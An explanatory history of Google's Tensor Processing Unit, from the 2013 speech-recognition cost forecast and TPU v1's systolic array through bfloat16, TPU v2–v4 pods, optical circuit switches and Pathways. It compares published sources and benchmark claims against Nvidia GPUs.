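# Google Brain and the Tensor Processing Unit: designing chips and neural networks together

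## The 2013 speech-recognition forecast and the decision to build a chip

The Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is a chip that Google designed for neural networks and has used in its data centers since 2015. Google's engineers developed it by co-design, choosing the models, number formats, compiler, chip and network together so that each suited the others. Much of the work on the models came from Google Brain, the deep learning research team that Jeff Dean, Greg Corrado and Andrew Ng started in 2011 inside Google X, the company's laboratory for speculative projects. Google merged the team with DeepMind in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind. Google based the case for the chip on a rough 2013 estimate of what it would cost to offer a new speech recognizer to everyone who might want it.

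### What a neural network costs to run

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. A layer is a set of neurons that share the same inputs, so computing a layer means multiplying a list of inputs by a matrix of weights. A layer with 2,000 inputs and 2,000 outputs has four million weights, so one pass takes four million multiplications and about as many additions, but applies the simple function only 2,000 times. Nearly all the work in a stack of such layers is therefore matrix multiplication.

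Training is adjusting a network's weights on data until the network performs its task. Inference is running the trained network to answer requests. A company pays for training when it makes a model, but it pays for inference every time somebody uses the model, so the cost of inference grows with the number of users.

The energy and time this arithmetic takes depend on the chip. A central processing unit (CPU), the ordinary processor in a server, can run any program. Norman Jouppi, the TPU's senior architect, noted in *Architectures for the AI Era* (2025) that a CPU multiplying matrices uses more energy on control logic and fetching data than on the calculation itself. A graphics processing unit (GPU) does many calculations at once. It began as a chip for drawing images, but researchers found in the 2000s that it also suited neural networks. Dean (2022), in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*,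 cites speedups of nearly 20 times in 2004 and up to 72.6 times in 2008. GPUs still have to serve graphics and scientific computing as well, and Jouppi told the computing society ACM (2025) that they have "baggage from multiple application domains".

A custom chip, or application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), avoids that overhead because its designers fix the circuits for one kind of work before manufacture. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a middle option between the GPU and the ASIC. Engineers can rewire it after they buy it, but this makes it somewhat slower and less energy-efficient than an ASIC.

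Neural networks are unusually well suited to a custom chip. *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture and Chip Design* (Dean, 2019) gives three reasons: they tolerate imprecise numbers, they use a handful of operations repeatedly, and they have no need for much of the machinery that CPU designers added over forty years to speed up general programs, such as circuits that predict the next instruction. The tolerance for imprecision alone can save a lot of energy and chip area. Multiplying 8-bit integers takes about a sixth of the energy and area of multiplying 16-bit floating-point numbers, according to figures cited in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017).

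The drawback of a custom chip is that it takes a long time to build. Dean estimated that a chip usually takes 18 to 24 months from start to installation, after which it must stay in service for at least three years to pay for itself. Whoever orders one therefore has to predict what neural networks will look like two to five years later.

### Why Google had said no since 2006

Google's engineers discussed using GPUs, FPGAs or custom chips in its data centers as early as 2006, according to Jouppi and colleagues, but for years the company decided against it. The engineers concluded that the few programs able to use such hardware could run almost for free on spare capacity, since a company that buys enough servers for its busiest hours has idle ones the rest of the time. "It's hard to improve on free," Jouppi and colleagues wrote. This reasoning was sound only while those programs stayed small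 enough to run on the spare capacity.

Google Brain's early work ran on Google's ordinary machines. Dean had believed since his student days that neural networks mainly lacked computing power. His 1990 undergraduate thesis was on training them with 64 processors at once, and he later estimated that they had needed about a million times more power. At Google he had far more processors. In 2011 and 2012 a small team built DistBelief, which spread the training of one network over many machines. In one well-known experiment, the researchers used 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores for three days to train a network on frames from YouTube videos. Some of its neurons came to respond to faces or cats, though nobody had labeled either.

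The preference for CPUs lasted a while. *Google's First Tensor Processing Unit*, a history of the project from The Chip Letter, repeats a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* about Alex Krizhevsky, whose image-recognition network had won a major contest in 2012. When Krizhevsky arrived at Google in 2013, he found the existing models running on CPUs, and he bought a GPU machine at a local electronics store and put it in a closet down the hall.

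Neural networks cut the rate of wrongly transcribed words in speech recognition by 30% compared with older methods, which Jouppi and colleagues call the biggest gain in 20 years. By mid-2012 Google's speech models were good enough that it wanted to offer them to hundreds of millions of people. Inference at that scale would take more than idle machines, so the argument for relying on spare capacity no longer held.

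### The arithmetic of three minutes a day

The forecast considered what would happen if people used voice search for three minutes a day and neural networks running on CPUs recognized the speech. Jouppi and colleagues report that Google would have needed to double its data centers. Three minutes was far more than people then spoke to their phones, but Dean calls the assumptions "bold-but-still-plausible" because people would talk to their phones more once speech recognition improved.

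The estimate works roughly as follows, using illustrative numbers rather than Google's. If 100 million people each speak for 180 seconds a day, they produce 1.8 × 10^10 seconds of audio. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the servers have to keep up with about 208,000 simultaneous streams on average.

People do not spread their talking evenly over the day, however, and a company must buy for the peak. If the busiest moment is three times the average, the count rises to 625,000 streams. Nor can Google simply lend the night side of the planet's machines to the day side. Jouppi, in The Next Platform's *First In-Depth Look at Google's TPU Architecture*, explained that a voice search made in Singapore has to run in the data center there. The whole estimate is then one product:

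servers needed = users × (seconds per day ÷ 86,400) × peak factor × servers per stream

The forecast multiplies its terms together, so an error of a factor of two in any of them throws the answer off by the same factor. The number of users and the three minutes are guesses about behavior. The last term, how much of a server one speaker occupies, depends on the size of the network and on the processor, and is the only one a better chip can change.

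In describing the forecast, neither Dean nor Jouppi and colleagues say how much computing each stream needed or how large the fleet was that would have doubled, so nobody outside Google can check the result from their accounts. We can still work backward from an assumed fleet of a million servers (again an illustration). For 625,000 streams to need a million more, each speaker would have to tie up 1.6 servers, which seems a lot for one voice. With a billion users and the same peak factor, there are 6.25 million streams, and each needs 0.16 of a server, or two to three cores of a 16-core machine, which is easier to believe. Stellar Moments' summary of a talk at Princeton also quotes Dean giving the figure of a billion, but the summary is a weak source, and Dean's 2019 paper gives no user count for the calculation.

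Estimates of the need also differ. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) put it at "2X-3X times whole fleet" in their August 2017 conference slides, *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, but at a doubling in their paper of the same year. The difference hardly mattered for the decision. According to Dean, even a doubling meant pouring concrete and signing wind-power contracts as well as buying computers, and speech was only one of many products that could use neural networks. Waiting for faster CPUs was not promising either. Their speed had doubled every two years or less until about 2010, but by the late 2010s computer architects expected the next doubling to take 20 years.

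The slides describe this as preparing for a "success-disaster," in which the product works and people love it, but the company can't afford to run it.

### An inference chip, in a hurry

The forecast ruled out CPUs, but it did not by itself show that Google should design a chip, because Google could immediately buy GPUs, which already ran neural networks well. The case against relying on GPUs had to be about cost. The Chip Letter adds that depending on a single supplier for something so central would have been risky. This strategic motive is plausible, but it is the historian's interpretation, and Jouppi and colleagues give only the economic reason.

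They therefore aimed for ten times the performance of GPUs at the same cost. A much smaller gain would have been hard to justify, because a custom chip is expensive to design and might arrive late or suit the wrong networks.

Google's engineers first tried FPGAs, a cheaper option than a custom chip, but dropped them as the main plan after finding that they could not compete with the GPUs of the time. According to a retrospective by team members quoted in The Chip Letter, the FPGA version still reached the data center six months before the custom chip and served as a "pipe cleaner" for the procedures that Google would need to install any new accelerator.

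Most of the other design choices followed from the need to deploy quickly. The chip would handle only inference, where demand was forecast to surge, and Google would buy GPUs for training. In 2014 it bought 40,000 from Nvidia for about $130 million ($3,250 each), according to The Chip Letter. The TPU would sit on a card that plugged into existing servers through PCIe, the standard connection for add-on hardware, as a GPU does. A tighter link with the CPU might have run faster, but it could also have delayed deployment. To simplify the hardware further, the server would send the chip its instructions, so that the chip did not have to fetch them itself.

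A chip that ran only the speech network of 2013 could have been obsolete by the time it was ready, so Jouppi and colleagues aimed to make theirs flexible enough to run the networks of 2015 and later. They also required it to run applications that Google's programmers had already written for CPUs and GPUs. The chips were working in the data centers 15 months after the project began.

### Who started the project

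Several people have a claim, and the published accounts distribute the credit differently.

Jouppi and colleagues do not say who made the forecast in their 2017 paper. They write that "a projection" changed the conversation, and in their acknowledgments they thank two Google engineers, Luiz Barroso and James Laudon, "for helping start the project". Dean, one of the paper's more than seventy authors, is almost as impersonal in his own 2019 account, where he writes that "one back of the envelope calculation" showed the doubling and that "we" decided to build accelerators. The retelling in Stellar Moments attributes the calculation to Dean. Better support for that attribution comes from another participant, Jonathan Ross, who left Google to found the chip company Groq and now works at Nvidia.

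Ross told the story in Julia Turc's interview *An endless demand for compute* (2026). The speech team had a model so expensive to run that Google limited it to owners of its Nexus phones. Ross heard about the problem over lunch with the team in New York and began moving the model onto an FPGA as a "20% project", Google's name for work that employees choose for themselves and do alongside their jobs. Then Dean analyzed what the extra capacity would cost and, as Ross remembers it, concluded "let's just do an ASIC instead". So Ross claims the prototype and gives Dean the argument that turned it into a chip. (He also says that the speech model transcribed better than human beings. The 2017 paper has only the 30% improvement over older software.)

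Each version of this story probably comes from Ross himself, who had a company to promote for much of the time he was telling it. He gave much the same account on the podcast Modern CTO. The World Economic Forum's biographical page, *Jonathan Ross*, credits him with having begun "what became" the TPU and with designing core elements of the first chip. Social Capital, whose author invested in Groq, describes him as working on advertising by day and on the accelerator at night. Jouppi and colleagues independently confirm that the project began with FPGAs. They include Ross in a mostly alphabetical list of authors but do not say who built the FPGA version.

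Jouppi can most clearly be credited with the design, though he does not claim the idea was his. According to The Next Platform, he joined Google in 2013 after talking with Dean at a conference, and Google was already considering several options for an inference chip when he arrived.

The dates differ partly because they refer to different events. In April 2017 Google Cloud traced the need for the chip back "about six years", to 2011, when Google was starting to put expensive neural networks into its products. The forecast was made in 2013. Jouppi dates the start of the project to late 2013, and the 2017 conference slides date it to 2014. Counting back 15 months from the first installations in early 2015 gives a date around the start of 2014. Ross's FPGA work must have begun before the decision to build an ASIC, but his accounts give no date for it.

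## The first three generations: from running models to training them

In TPU v1, the chip Google installed in early 2015, a single unit that multiplies matrices takes up about a quarter of the area, and memory that keeps intermediate results nearby takes up nearly a third. Control logic takes up 2%, far less than in a CPU or GPU.

### How TPU v1 multiplies matrices

The matrix unit is a systolic array, a 256-by-256 grid of multipliers that pass data to their neighbors so that each value fetched from memory is reused many times. Each cell holds one weight. On each clock cycle, the cell multiplies its weight by the number arriving from the left and adds the product to the sum arriving from above.

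Chao and Saeta (2019), in *Cloud TPU*, work through a three-by-three array. In TPU v1's layout, a layer with three inputs and three outputs would run as follows:

1. The weights move in from the top and stay put.
2. At the first tick, input 1 enters the top-left cell. The cell sends the product down and passes the input on to the right.
3. At the second tick, input 2 enters the left cell of the second row, which adds its own product to the sum from above. The top-left cell is already working on the next example.
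4. At the third tick, input 3 enters the third row, and the finished first output leaves the bottom of the first column. The second and third outputs follow, one tick apart.

Processing three examples takes seven ticks and 27 multiplications, but the array reads only 18 numbers: nine weights and nine inputs. A processor that fetched both numbers for every multiplication would read 54. The full-size array reads each input once and uses it in 256 multiplications. This saves a lot of energy, because reading a large on-chip memory uses much more power than arithmetic. The chip splits bigger matrices into 256 × 256 tiles and loads the next tile while it works on the current one.

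A multiplication and an addition count as two operations, and the clock ticks 700 million times a second, so the peak speed is

65,536 multipliers × 2 operations × 700 million = 92 trillion operations per second

The chip can fit so many multipliers because they handle only 8-bit integers. Developers trained a network in floating point and then rounded its numbers to integers with 256 possible values, a step known as quantization. The chip adds up the products in 32 bits so that long sums do not overflow. It can also handle 16-bit integers, an option Chao and Saeta describe as "insurance", but it runs at a quarter of the speed when both numbers are 16-bit.

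### A limit of seven milliseconds

A processor handles requests more efficiently in batches because it can read each weight once for the whole batch. But larger batches make users wait longer. For one application, the developers required 99% of answers to arrive within 7 milliseconds. Jouppi and colleagues found that an Intel Haswell CPU and an Nvidia K80 GPU could come close to this limit only with batches of 16, which held them to 42% and 37% of their maximum throughput. TPU v1 met the limit with batches of 200, at 80% of its maximum. It answered 225,000 requests per second, compared with about 13,500 for the GPU and 5,500 for the CPU.

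CPUs and GPUs use caches, instruction prediction and many simultaneous threads to speed up the average request, but these features also make response times vary. This is a problem because whether a service meets its response-time limit depends on the slowest 1% of requests. TPU v1 has none of these features and runs only one thread, so its timing is predictable.

This advantage was partly luck. In 2014 some people at Google expected developers to accept large batches, since one of the main planned uses was processing images offline. Instead, many teams running interactive services wanted the chip. One team had asked for a response-time limit of 10 milliseconds in 2014 and tightened it to 7 when it moved its program to the TPU.

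### Six production networks

Jouppi and colleagues measured the chip on six networks that represented 95% of its workload in July 2016. Two were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), stacks of layers in which every neuron receives every output of the previous layer. Two were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process sequences such as text or speech step by step. The other two were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small set of weights across an image or a game board. The six included part of Google Translate, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, and RankBrain, which helps rank search results.

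| Network | Multiply-adds per byte of weights | Trillion operations per second (peak 92) | Speed relative to Haswell CPU | Speed relative to K80 GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | 200 | 12.3 | 41.0 | 16.7 |
| MLP1 | 168 | 9.7 | 18.5 | 60.0 |
| LSTM0 | 64 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| LSTM1 | 96 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| CNN0 | 2,888 | 86.0 | 40.3 | 25.4 |
| CNN1 | 1,750 | 14.1 | 71.0 | 26.3 |

TPU v1 was on average 29.2 times as fast as the CPU and 15.3 times as fast as the GPU, chip for chip, when results are weighted by how much Google used each type of network. The weighting affects these averages because MLPs made up 61% of the load and LSTMs only 29%. A geometric mean that treats the six networks equally gives 14.5 and 13.2. On LSTM1, the TPU was no faster than the K80 GPU.

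The CPU comparison also somewhat overstates the TPU's advantage. The CPU ran in floating point. Google's engineers had converted only one network to 8-bit integers for the CPU, and it ran about 3.5 times faster that way. If every network gained as much, the TPU's advantage over the CPU would fall from 29 times to about 8 times.

### The memory was too slow

Only CNN0 came near the peak of 92 trillion operations per second. The reason is that TPU v1 could read just 34 gigabytes of weights per second from its main memory. MLP0 ran in batches of 200, so it used each one-byte weight for 200 multiply-adds before the chip had to fetch another. The memory therefore allowed at most

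34 billion bytes per second × 200 multiply-adds per byte × 2 = 13.6 trillion operations per second

The measured speed was 12.3 trillion operations per second. A program like this is memory-bound, meaning that its speed is limited by how fast data arrives from memory rather than how fast the chip can calculate. Both MLPs and both LSTMs were memory-bound. To keep all the multipliers busy, a program would have to use each weight about 1,350 times per read, but MLP0 already took 10 milliseconds with a batch of 250.

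LSTM1 also left many multipliers doing no useful work, because its 600 × 600 matrices needed nine 256 × 256 tiles but filled only 61% of them.

Jouppi and colleagues simulated several changes to the chip. A 512 × 512 array made it slightly slower on average, and a faster clock hardly helped. Switching to the type of memory used in the K80 would have multiplied the weighted speed by 3.9, or by 3.2 after allowing for communication with the server, for about 10 more watts per chip. The 15-month schedule had not left time to design the necessary circuits. Even without this change, the chip's peak speed was so high that it beat the alternatives by a wide margin while reaching only a small fraction of that peak.

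### Was the K80 a fair opponent?

Nvidia objected that Google had picked an old GPU. Ian Buck, Nvidia's head of accelerated computing, pointed out in The Next Platform's *Does Google's TPU Investment Make Sense Going Forward?* (2017) that Nvidia had designed the K80's architecture in 2009 for scientific computing, before research on deep learning with GPUs took off. Nvidia's 2016 P40 supported 8-bit integers and reached 47 trillion operations per second. In Nvidia's own test, the P40 handled 560,000 inferences per second, twice the TPU's 280,000, with a limit of 10 milliseconds for each inference.

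That factor of two is hard to trust because the two figures appear to come from different networks. According to The Next Platform, Nvidia used GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, but the TPU's 280,000 matches the figure that Jouppi and colleagues give for MLP0. Inferences per second depend heavily on the network, and TPU v1 ran 360,000 on MLP1 but 4,700 on CNN1.

*A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2018) contains the fullest defense of comparing TPU v1 with the K80 GPU. Nvidia announced the K80 in November 2014, shortly before Google deployed the TPU, and both chips were made with a 28-nanometer process. Newer GPUs took 5 to 23 months after their announcement to reach the big commercial clouds. The P40, one of these newer GPUs, lacked error checking on its internal memory, so Google would not install it in its data centers and could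 not run its production programs on it. The P40 used up to 250 watts, while TPU v1 typically used 40.

The K80 was therefore a reasonable stand-in for what Google could have bought in 2015. The comparison is less useful for judging whether a custom chip would keep its lead once Nvidia designed GPUs with neural networks in mind.

### Why training needed a supercomputer

In late 2014, while the factory was still making TPU v1, Google's engineers realized that training had become the bottleneck in producing new models. Jouppi recalled that many people thought a training chip would be too complicated to build, but his team decided to build both a training chip and a supercomputer.

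Training repeats three steps. The network first processes some examples, as in inference. A backward pass then works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and an update changes the weights slightly. The first step is less than a third of the work. The chip also has to keep intermediate results for the backward pass, which can take ten times as much memory as the weights. The updates can be tiny, so 8-bit integers are too coarse to represent them. Researchers also keep inventing new training methods, so the hardware has to be more flexible than an inference chip.

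Training also takes far more computation. One inference takes about a billion operations, while a training run takes 10^18 to 10^21 or more, according to Cutress's notes on a Google talk in *Hot Chips 2020 Live Blog* (2020). Norrie, Patil and colleagues report in *Google's Training Chips Revealed* (2020) that Google's production networks would have needed 60 to 400 days to train on a single TPU v2 chip. Even a chip ten times as fast would have needed 6 to 40 days per training run.

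Google therefore had to use hundreds of chips for one neural network. That is easy for inference, because each chip can process a different user's request independently. In training, all the chips have to synchronize their weights after every step, so the connections between them matter as much as the chips themselves.

### The design of TPU v2

Google deployed TPU v2 in 2017 and announced in May that it would also rent it out through a cloud service (Feldman, 2017, *Google Reveals Major Upgrade and Expanded Role for TPU*). The design team was small and in a hurry, and one of its rules was "Don't invent anything more than necessary". It added matrix units to a vector processor, a well-understood type of processor that works on whole lists of numbers.

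The engineers fixed the memory problem with high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor. Chao and Saeta give a bandwidth of 2,400 gigabytes per second for a board of four chips, or 600 per chip, about 18 times as much as TPU v1. The same board had a peak of 180 trillion operations per second. By the calculation used above, a program had to use each two-byte weight about 75 times per read to reach that peak, down from 1,350. The faster memory also helped inference. With the same batch size, TPU v2 ran LSTM0 at 5.6 times the speed of TPU v1, although its peak speed was half as high.

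They also replaced the single 256 × 256 array with smaller 128 × 128 arrays, one in each of the chip's two cores. In simulations of convolutional networks, four small arrays kept 37–48% of their multipliers busy, compared with 22–30% for one large array with the same number of multipliers. Small arrays do better because a matrix usually fills small tiles more completely. A 600 × 600 matrix, for example, fills 88% of the 128 × 128 tiles it needs, but only 61% of the 256 × 256 tiles. Arrays of 64 × 64 would have done slightly better, but each array needs wiring around its edge, and at that size the wiring began to take more room than the multipliers.

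Google put a router and four network links on every chip and connected 256 chips into a pod. The chips form a 16 × 16 torus, a grid whose opposite edges are joined. In an ordinary grid, a message between opposite corners would cross 30 links, but joining the edges cuts the longest route to 16. Jouppi estimates that the links were 50 times faster and 10 times cheaper than Ethernet, the standard data-center network, because they needed no layers of networking software and could mostly use short copper connections.

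A torus suits training because the chips exchange data in a regular pattern. Each chip processes its own share of the examples and calculates a change to the weights. The chips then add up these changes by passing running totals around the rows and columns until every chip has the same sum.

This made it practical to train synchronously, with every chip finishing a step before any chip begins the next. In Google's earlier systems, each machine sent its changes to central servers whenever it was ready, so slow machines did not hold up fast ones. But the central servers became a bottleneck as the system grew, and internal studies suggested that synchronous training worked better with the same resources. Synchronous training had been hard on shared machines because at least one usually lagged behind the rest. In a pod with its own network, the chips finish at nearly the same time.

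Much of the remaining complexity went into XLA, the compiler that turns a neural network program into instructions for TPUs. TPU v2 has no caches to hold the data a program is likely to need next. XLA can instead plan every transfer in advance, because a neural network program specifies the size of its matrices and the order of its operations. It also merges operations, for example by applying a neuron's simple function to the results of a matrix multiplication before sending them back to memory. Merging made programs between 1.8 and 6.3 times as fast on TPU v2. The compiler continued to improve after the chips were in place. Between two rounds of the industry benchmark MLPerf, six months apart, the median TPU result improved 2.1-fold, compared with 1.3-fold for GPUs.

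### bfloat16 and batch normalization

The number format in TPU v2 came from Google's software. To save space, its programs already stored 32-bit floating-point numbers by keeping only the first 16 bits. The format took the name bfloat16, with the "b" for Brain. A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale and a fraction that sets its precision:

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Approximate range |
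|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 8 | 23 | 10^-38 to 3 × 10^38 |
| float16 | 5 | 10 | 6 × 10^-8 to 65,504 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | 10^-38 to 3 × 10^38 |

Training produces many very small numbers. A value of 10^-9 becomes zero in float16, the standard 16-bit format, but stays nonzero in bfloat16. Programmers who use float16 have to multiply their numbers by a large factor to keep them in range and divide by it later, a technique called loss scaling. With bfloat16 they can skip this.

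The lower precision also makes the hardware smaller. A multiplier's size grows with the square of the number of bits it handles, which is the fraction bits plus one implied leading bit. A bfloat16 multiplier is therefore about 8² ÷ 11² = 0.53 times the size of a float16 one. But bfloat16 values near 1 are about 0.008 apart, so a long sum kept in that format would lose many small contributions. TPU v2 avoids this by multiplying in bfloat16 and adding in float32. Jouppi says this gave identical results to the existing software, so Google's researchers could move a model between CPUs, GPUs and TPUs.

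In the second case, the engineers had to change the chip because the models changed. Early in 2015, with the design under way, researchers introduced batch normalization, which rescales the values in a network by subtracting their mean across a batch and dividing by their standard deviation. It cut training time by a factor of up to 14, so Google's own researchers were unlikely to accept a chip that ran it badly. But it consists mostly of simple operations on long lists of numbers, which a matrix unit can't speed up. The engineers widened the vector unit from 128 lanes to 128 × 8 and added an instruction for inverse square roots. They would have had much less room to adapt if they had kept the design of TPU v1, which had only a fixed set of circuits for the work between matrix multiplications.

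### TPU v3 and the scaling results

TPU v3 followed in 2018. Most of the engineers were still getting TPU v2 into service, so the team changed little in the design. They doubled the number of matrix units, raised the clock speed from 700 to 940 megahertz, doubled the memory capacity and switched to liquid cooling. The chip was only 6% larger because they had learned to lay it out better. The pod grew from 256 chips to 1,024, and its peak performance rose from 11.5 petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP/s is 10^15 floating-point operations per second) to more than 100. "It seems quaint now, but we thought the 256-chip TPUv2 system was huge," the team wrote in a retrospective quoted in The Next Platform's *What Chip Startups Can Learn from Google's TPU Design Team*.

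Peak speed per chip rose 2.7 times, but memory bandwidth rose only about 1.35 times. Norrie and colleagues still measured an average speedup of about 1.8 times on both production programs and benchmarks, so the extra multipliers were being used despite the smaller increase in bandwidth.

They also tested how well six production programs scaled to 1,024 chips, where 100% would mean running 1,024 times as fast as on one chip. An image-recognition network, a translation network and a speech network all reached 99%. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, reached 96%. The two MLPs reached only 40% and 14%. The lower figure was for RankBrain, which ran about 143 times as fast on 1,024 chips as on one. A later, larger version of the other MLP reached 67%. Both MLPs rely on embeddings, large tables that turn items such as words into lists of numbers. Looking up scattered entries in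 a table involves little arithmetic and a lot of irregular memory traffic, which the matrix units cannot speed up.

Smaller jobs scaled less well. On ResNet-50, an image-recognition benchmark, 1,024 TPU v3 chips achieved 52% of the ideal speedup under MLPerf's rules, which require frequent pauses to test the network. Nvidia achieved 41% with 1,536 Volta GPUs.

### Comparing TPU v3 with Volta

Volta, which Nvidia announced in 2017, had its own matrix units and was a much stronger competitor than the K80. On five MLPerf programs that Google and Nvidia both submitted in May 2019, a TPU v3 chip was 1.8 times as fast as a TPU v2 chip and a Volta chip was 1.9 times as fast, so TPU v3 and Volta were roughly equal.

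Chao and Saeta compare the fastest complete systems instead. For a Transformer translation network, Google's system took 51 seconds and Nvidia's took 95. But Google used 1,024 chips and Nvidia 480, so the totals were about 52,000 and 46,000 chip-seconds. Of the five programs, only ResNet-50 took fewer chip-seconds on TPUs. Large systems usually lose some efficiency, so this calculation slightly disadvantages Google, but it suggests that each TPU was about as good as its rival and that the TPU's advantage came from connecting many chips.

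The results were much more lopsided on Google's production programs. On those that could run on both chips, Volta was only 0.4 times as fast as TPU v2, and TPU v3 was more than four times as fast as Volta. These results are weaker evidence about the hardware because the programs ran on Volta in 32-bit arithmetic, where the GPU's peak speed is an eighth of its 16-bit peak. Google's developers had not added the loss scaling that float16 requires, since they worked on TPUs every day and had little reason to tune their code for GPUs. The MLPs could not run on the GPUs at all because nobody had written the necessary embedding code.

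The TPU had a clearer advantage in cost. Volta's chip was more than twice as large as the TPU's, adjusted for manufacturing technology, and a 16-chip Volta system used 1.3 to 1.6 times as much power. Google Cloud also charged 1.6 to 2.9 times as much to rent a Volta as a TPU, though Google set both prices.

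## TPU v4 pods and the training of PaLM

Google began using TPU v4 in 2020. The chip's peak speed is 275 trillion operations per second, 2.2 times that of TPU v3. A pod has 4,096 chips, up from 1,024. Joining that many chips was difficult because synchronous training stops when any chip stops.

Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023) write in *TPU v4* that the main problem was the hosts, the ordinary servers that feed the chips. Each host serves four chips, so a pod has 1,024 hosts. If each host works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all 1,024 work at once only 36% of the time (0.999^1,024). If each works 99% of the time, the figure drops to about 0.003%.

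Because TPU v3 pods had fixed wiring, a job that needed 256 chips had to wait for 256 neighboring chips that were all healthy and idle. Nobody could use a new pod until technicians had installed and tested every chip and cable, so one late part delayed the whole pod.

### Cubes and mirrors

Google's solution was to build the pod from small blocks and make the connections between them adjustable:

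1. Sixteen hosts and their 64 chips fill one rack. Electrical cables join the chips into a 4 × 4 × 4 cube. An 8 × 8 × 8 cube would have needed several racks.
2. Each of the cube's six faces has 16 outgoing links, so 96 optical links leave the cube.
3. A torus joins opposite faces, so each link and its counterpart on the opposite face go to the same optical circuit switch, which makes 96 ÷ 2 = 48 switches.
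4. Every switch receives one pair of links from each of the 64 cubes. That takes 128 ports, and the switch has eight more for testing and repairs.

The full pod is a 16 × 16 × 16 torus. Under the two-dimensional layout of earlier pods, it would have been a 64 × 64 torus, where a cut through the middle crosses 128 links instead of 512 and the longest route is 64 links instead of 24.

An optical circuit switch uses tiny mirrors to redirect light between fibers. *Lightwave Fabrics* (Liu, Urata and colleagues, 2023) describes how a beam enters from one fiber, bounces off one mirror in each of two arrays and leaves through another fiber, while cameras monitor the mirrors so that software can correct their angles. The mirrors take milliseconds to turn, which is too slow to direct individual packets of data, as an ordinary network switch does, but fast enough for a training job, which keeps the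 same connections from start to finish. Because the switch only reflects light, it uses little power and works at any data rate the fiber can carry.

The switches, fibers and other optical parts make up less than 5% of the system's cost and use less than 3% of its power. Liu and colleagues estimate that a pod with optical switches costs 6% more than one with fixed optical wiring and uses 1% more power. With the packet switches that Google uses in its data centers, the pod would have cost 24% more and used 10% more power.

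The mirrors' speed advantage over packet switches may be modest. Jouppi and colleagues simulated a pod that used InfiniBand, a common supercomputer network, between groups of eight chips. Adding up the chips' weight changes took 1.8 to 2.4 times as long, but communication is only part of training, so the overall slowdown might be as little as 10%. The stronger argument for the mirrors was that they kept the pod usable when parts of it failed.

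### Working around failures

*Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024) explains what happens when a host breaks. Monitoring software alerts Borg, the program that assigns jobs to Google's machines. The job saves a checkpoint (a copy of its current state) if it still can, then stops. Borg chooses a healthy cube, the mirrors turn to connect it in place of the broken one, and the job resumes from its latest checkpoint. A failure still interrupts training, but the job does not have to wait for a repair.

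On an average day, 0.08% of a pod's hosts and 0.04% of its switches fail. A pod has 1,024 hosts and 48 switches, so a host fails on roughly four days out of five and a switch fails about every 52 days. Every cube connects to every switch, so a switch failure affects all the cubes. The chips then have to send data around the missing links, which made training steps 0.5% to 8.6% slower in tests on nine of Google's models.

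The switches also let Google tolerate less reliable hosts. Zu and colleagues say that with fixed wiring, a job on 1,024 hosts would need each host to be available 99.9% of the time, but only 99% with the switches. Liu and colleagues considered a pod running jobs of 1,024 chips each, with every host available 99.9% of the time. They calculated that the pod could support only one job with fixed wiring, using 25% of its chips, but three with optical switches, leaving the remaining quarter as spares.

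Most jobs are much smaller than this. On one day in November 2022, 29% of TPU v4 slices (a slice is the part of a pod assigned to one job) had fewer than 64 chips, and only 8% had 2,048 or more. The switches also help Borg fit jobs of different sizes into a pod, because it can build a 256-chip slice from any four idle cubes, wherever they are. Liu and colleagues report that Google kept more than 98% of its TPU v4 fleet in use, a higher share than with earlier pods, but they had no controlled experiment to show how much of the improvement came from the switches. Google could also start using each rack as soon as it was installed and tested.

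### Changing the network's shape

The engineers chose the switches for scale and reliability, and then found that using them to change the shape of a slice could also speed up training. The best shape depends on how programmers divide the work. In data parallelism, each group of chips processes different examples with its own copy of the model. In model parallelism, the chips split the weights of a single copy. In pipeline parallelism, different chips handle different layers. The chips send data in a different pattern for each method, and programmers usually combine the methods.

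Liu and colleagues compared shapes for three language models on all 4,096 chips:

| Model size (weights) | Best shape | Training speed relative to 16 × 16 × 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 35 billion | 8 × 16 × 32 | 1.54 |
| 70 billion | 4 × 4 × 256 | 3.32 |
| 150 billion | 16 × 16 × 16 | 1.00 |

The two smaller models used large batches for their size, so it was better to divide the examples among many chips and the weights among few, which suits a long, thin slice. The largest model had plenty of both kinds of parallelism and ran best on a cube. An automatic search chose the shape and the division of work together, so the mirrors do not account for all of the gains. Jouppi and colleagues used a similar search on 512-chip slices. It made a novice's setup for a language model 2.3 times as fast, but an expert's setup for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, only 1.2 times as fast.

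The switches can also twist the torus by shifting the links that join its opposite edges, which shortens the longest routes. On a 4 × 4 × 8 slice, this increased throughput by a factor of 1.63 when every chip sent data to every other chip. Recommendation models produce this kind of traffic when they look up embeddings in tables spread across many chips.

TPU v4 handles these lookups in SparseCores, small units that fetch scattered table entries while the matrix units do other work. They use about 5% of the chip's area and power. Without them, one of Google's recommendation models ran five to seven times slower because its tables had to be stored in the hosts' memory.

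### Pathways: one program across several pods

PaLM, the language model that Google announced in April 2022, was trained on more chips than a single pod contains. Programs written in JAX, one of Google's frameworks for neural networks, could not extend beyond one pod. In JAX, every host runs its own copy of the program and sends instructions only to its own chips. The instructions arrive quickly because they travel over the short connection inside the server, but the chips could exchange data only over the pod's own network.

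*Pathways* (Barham, Chowdhery and colleagues, 2022) describes the software, developed partly by Dean, that removed this limit. Pathways has a single controller, so a researcher writes one program and requests a number of virtual chips. The system then assigns real chips, in several pods if necessary, and moves data between them.

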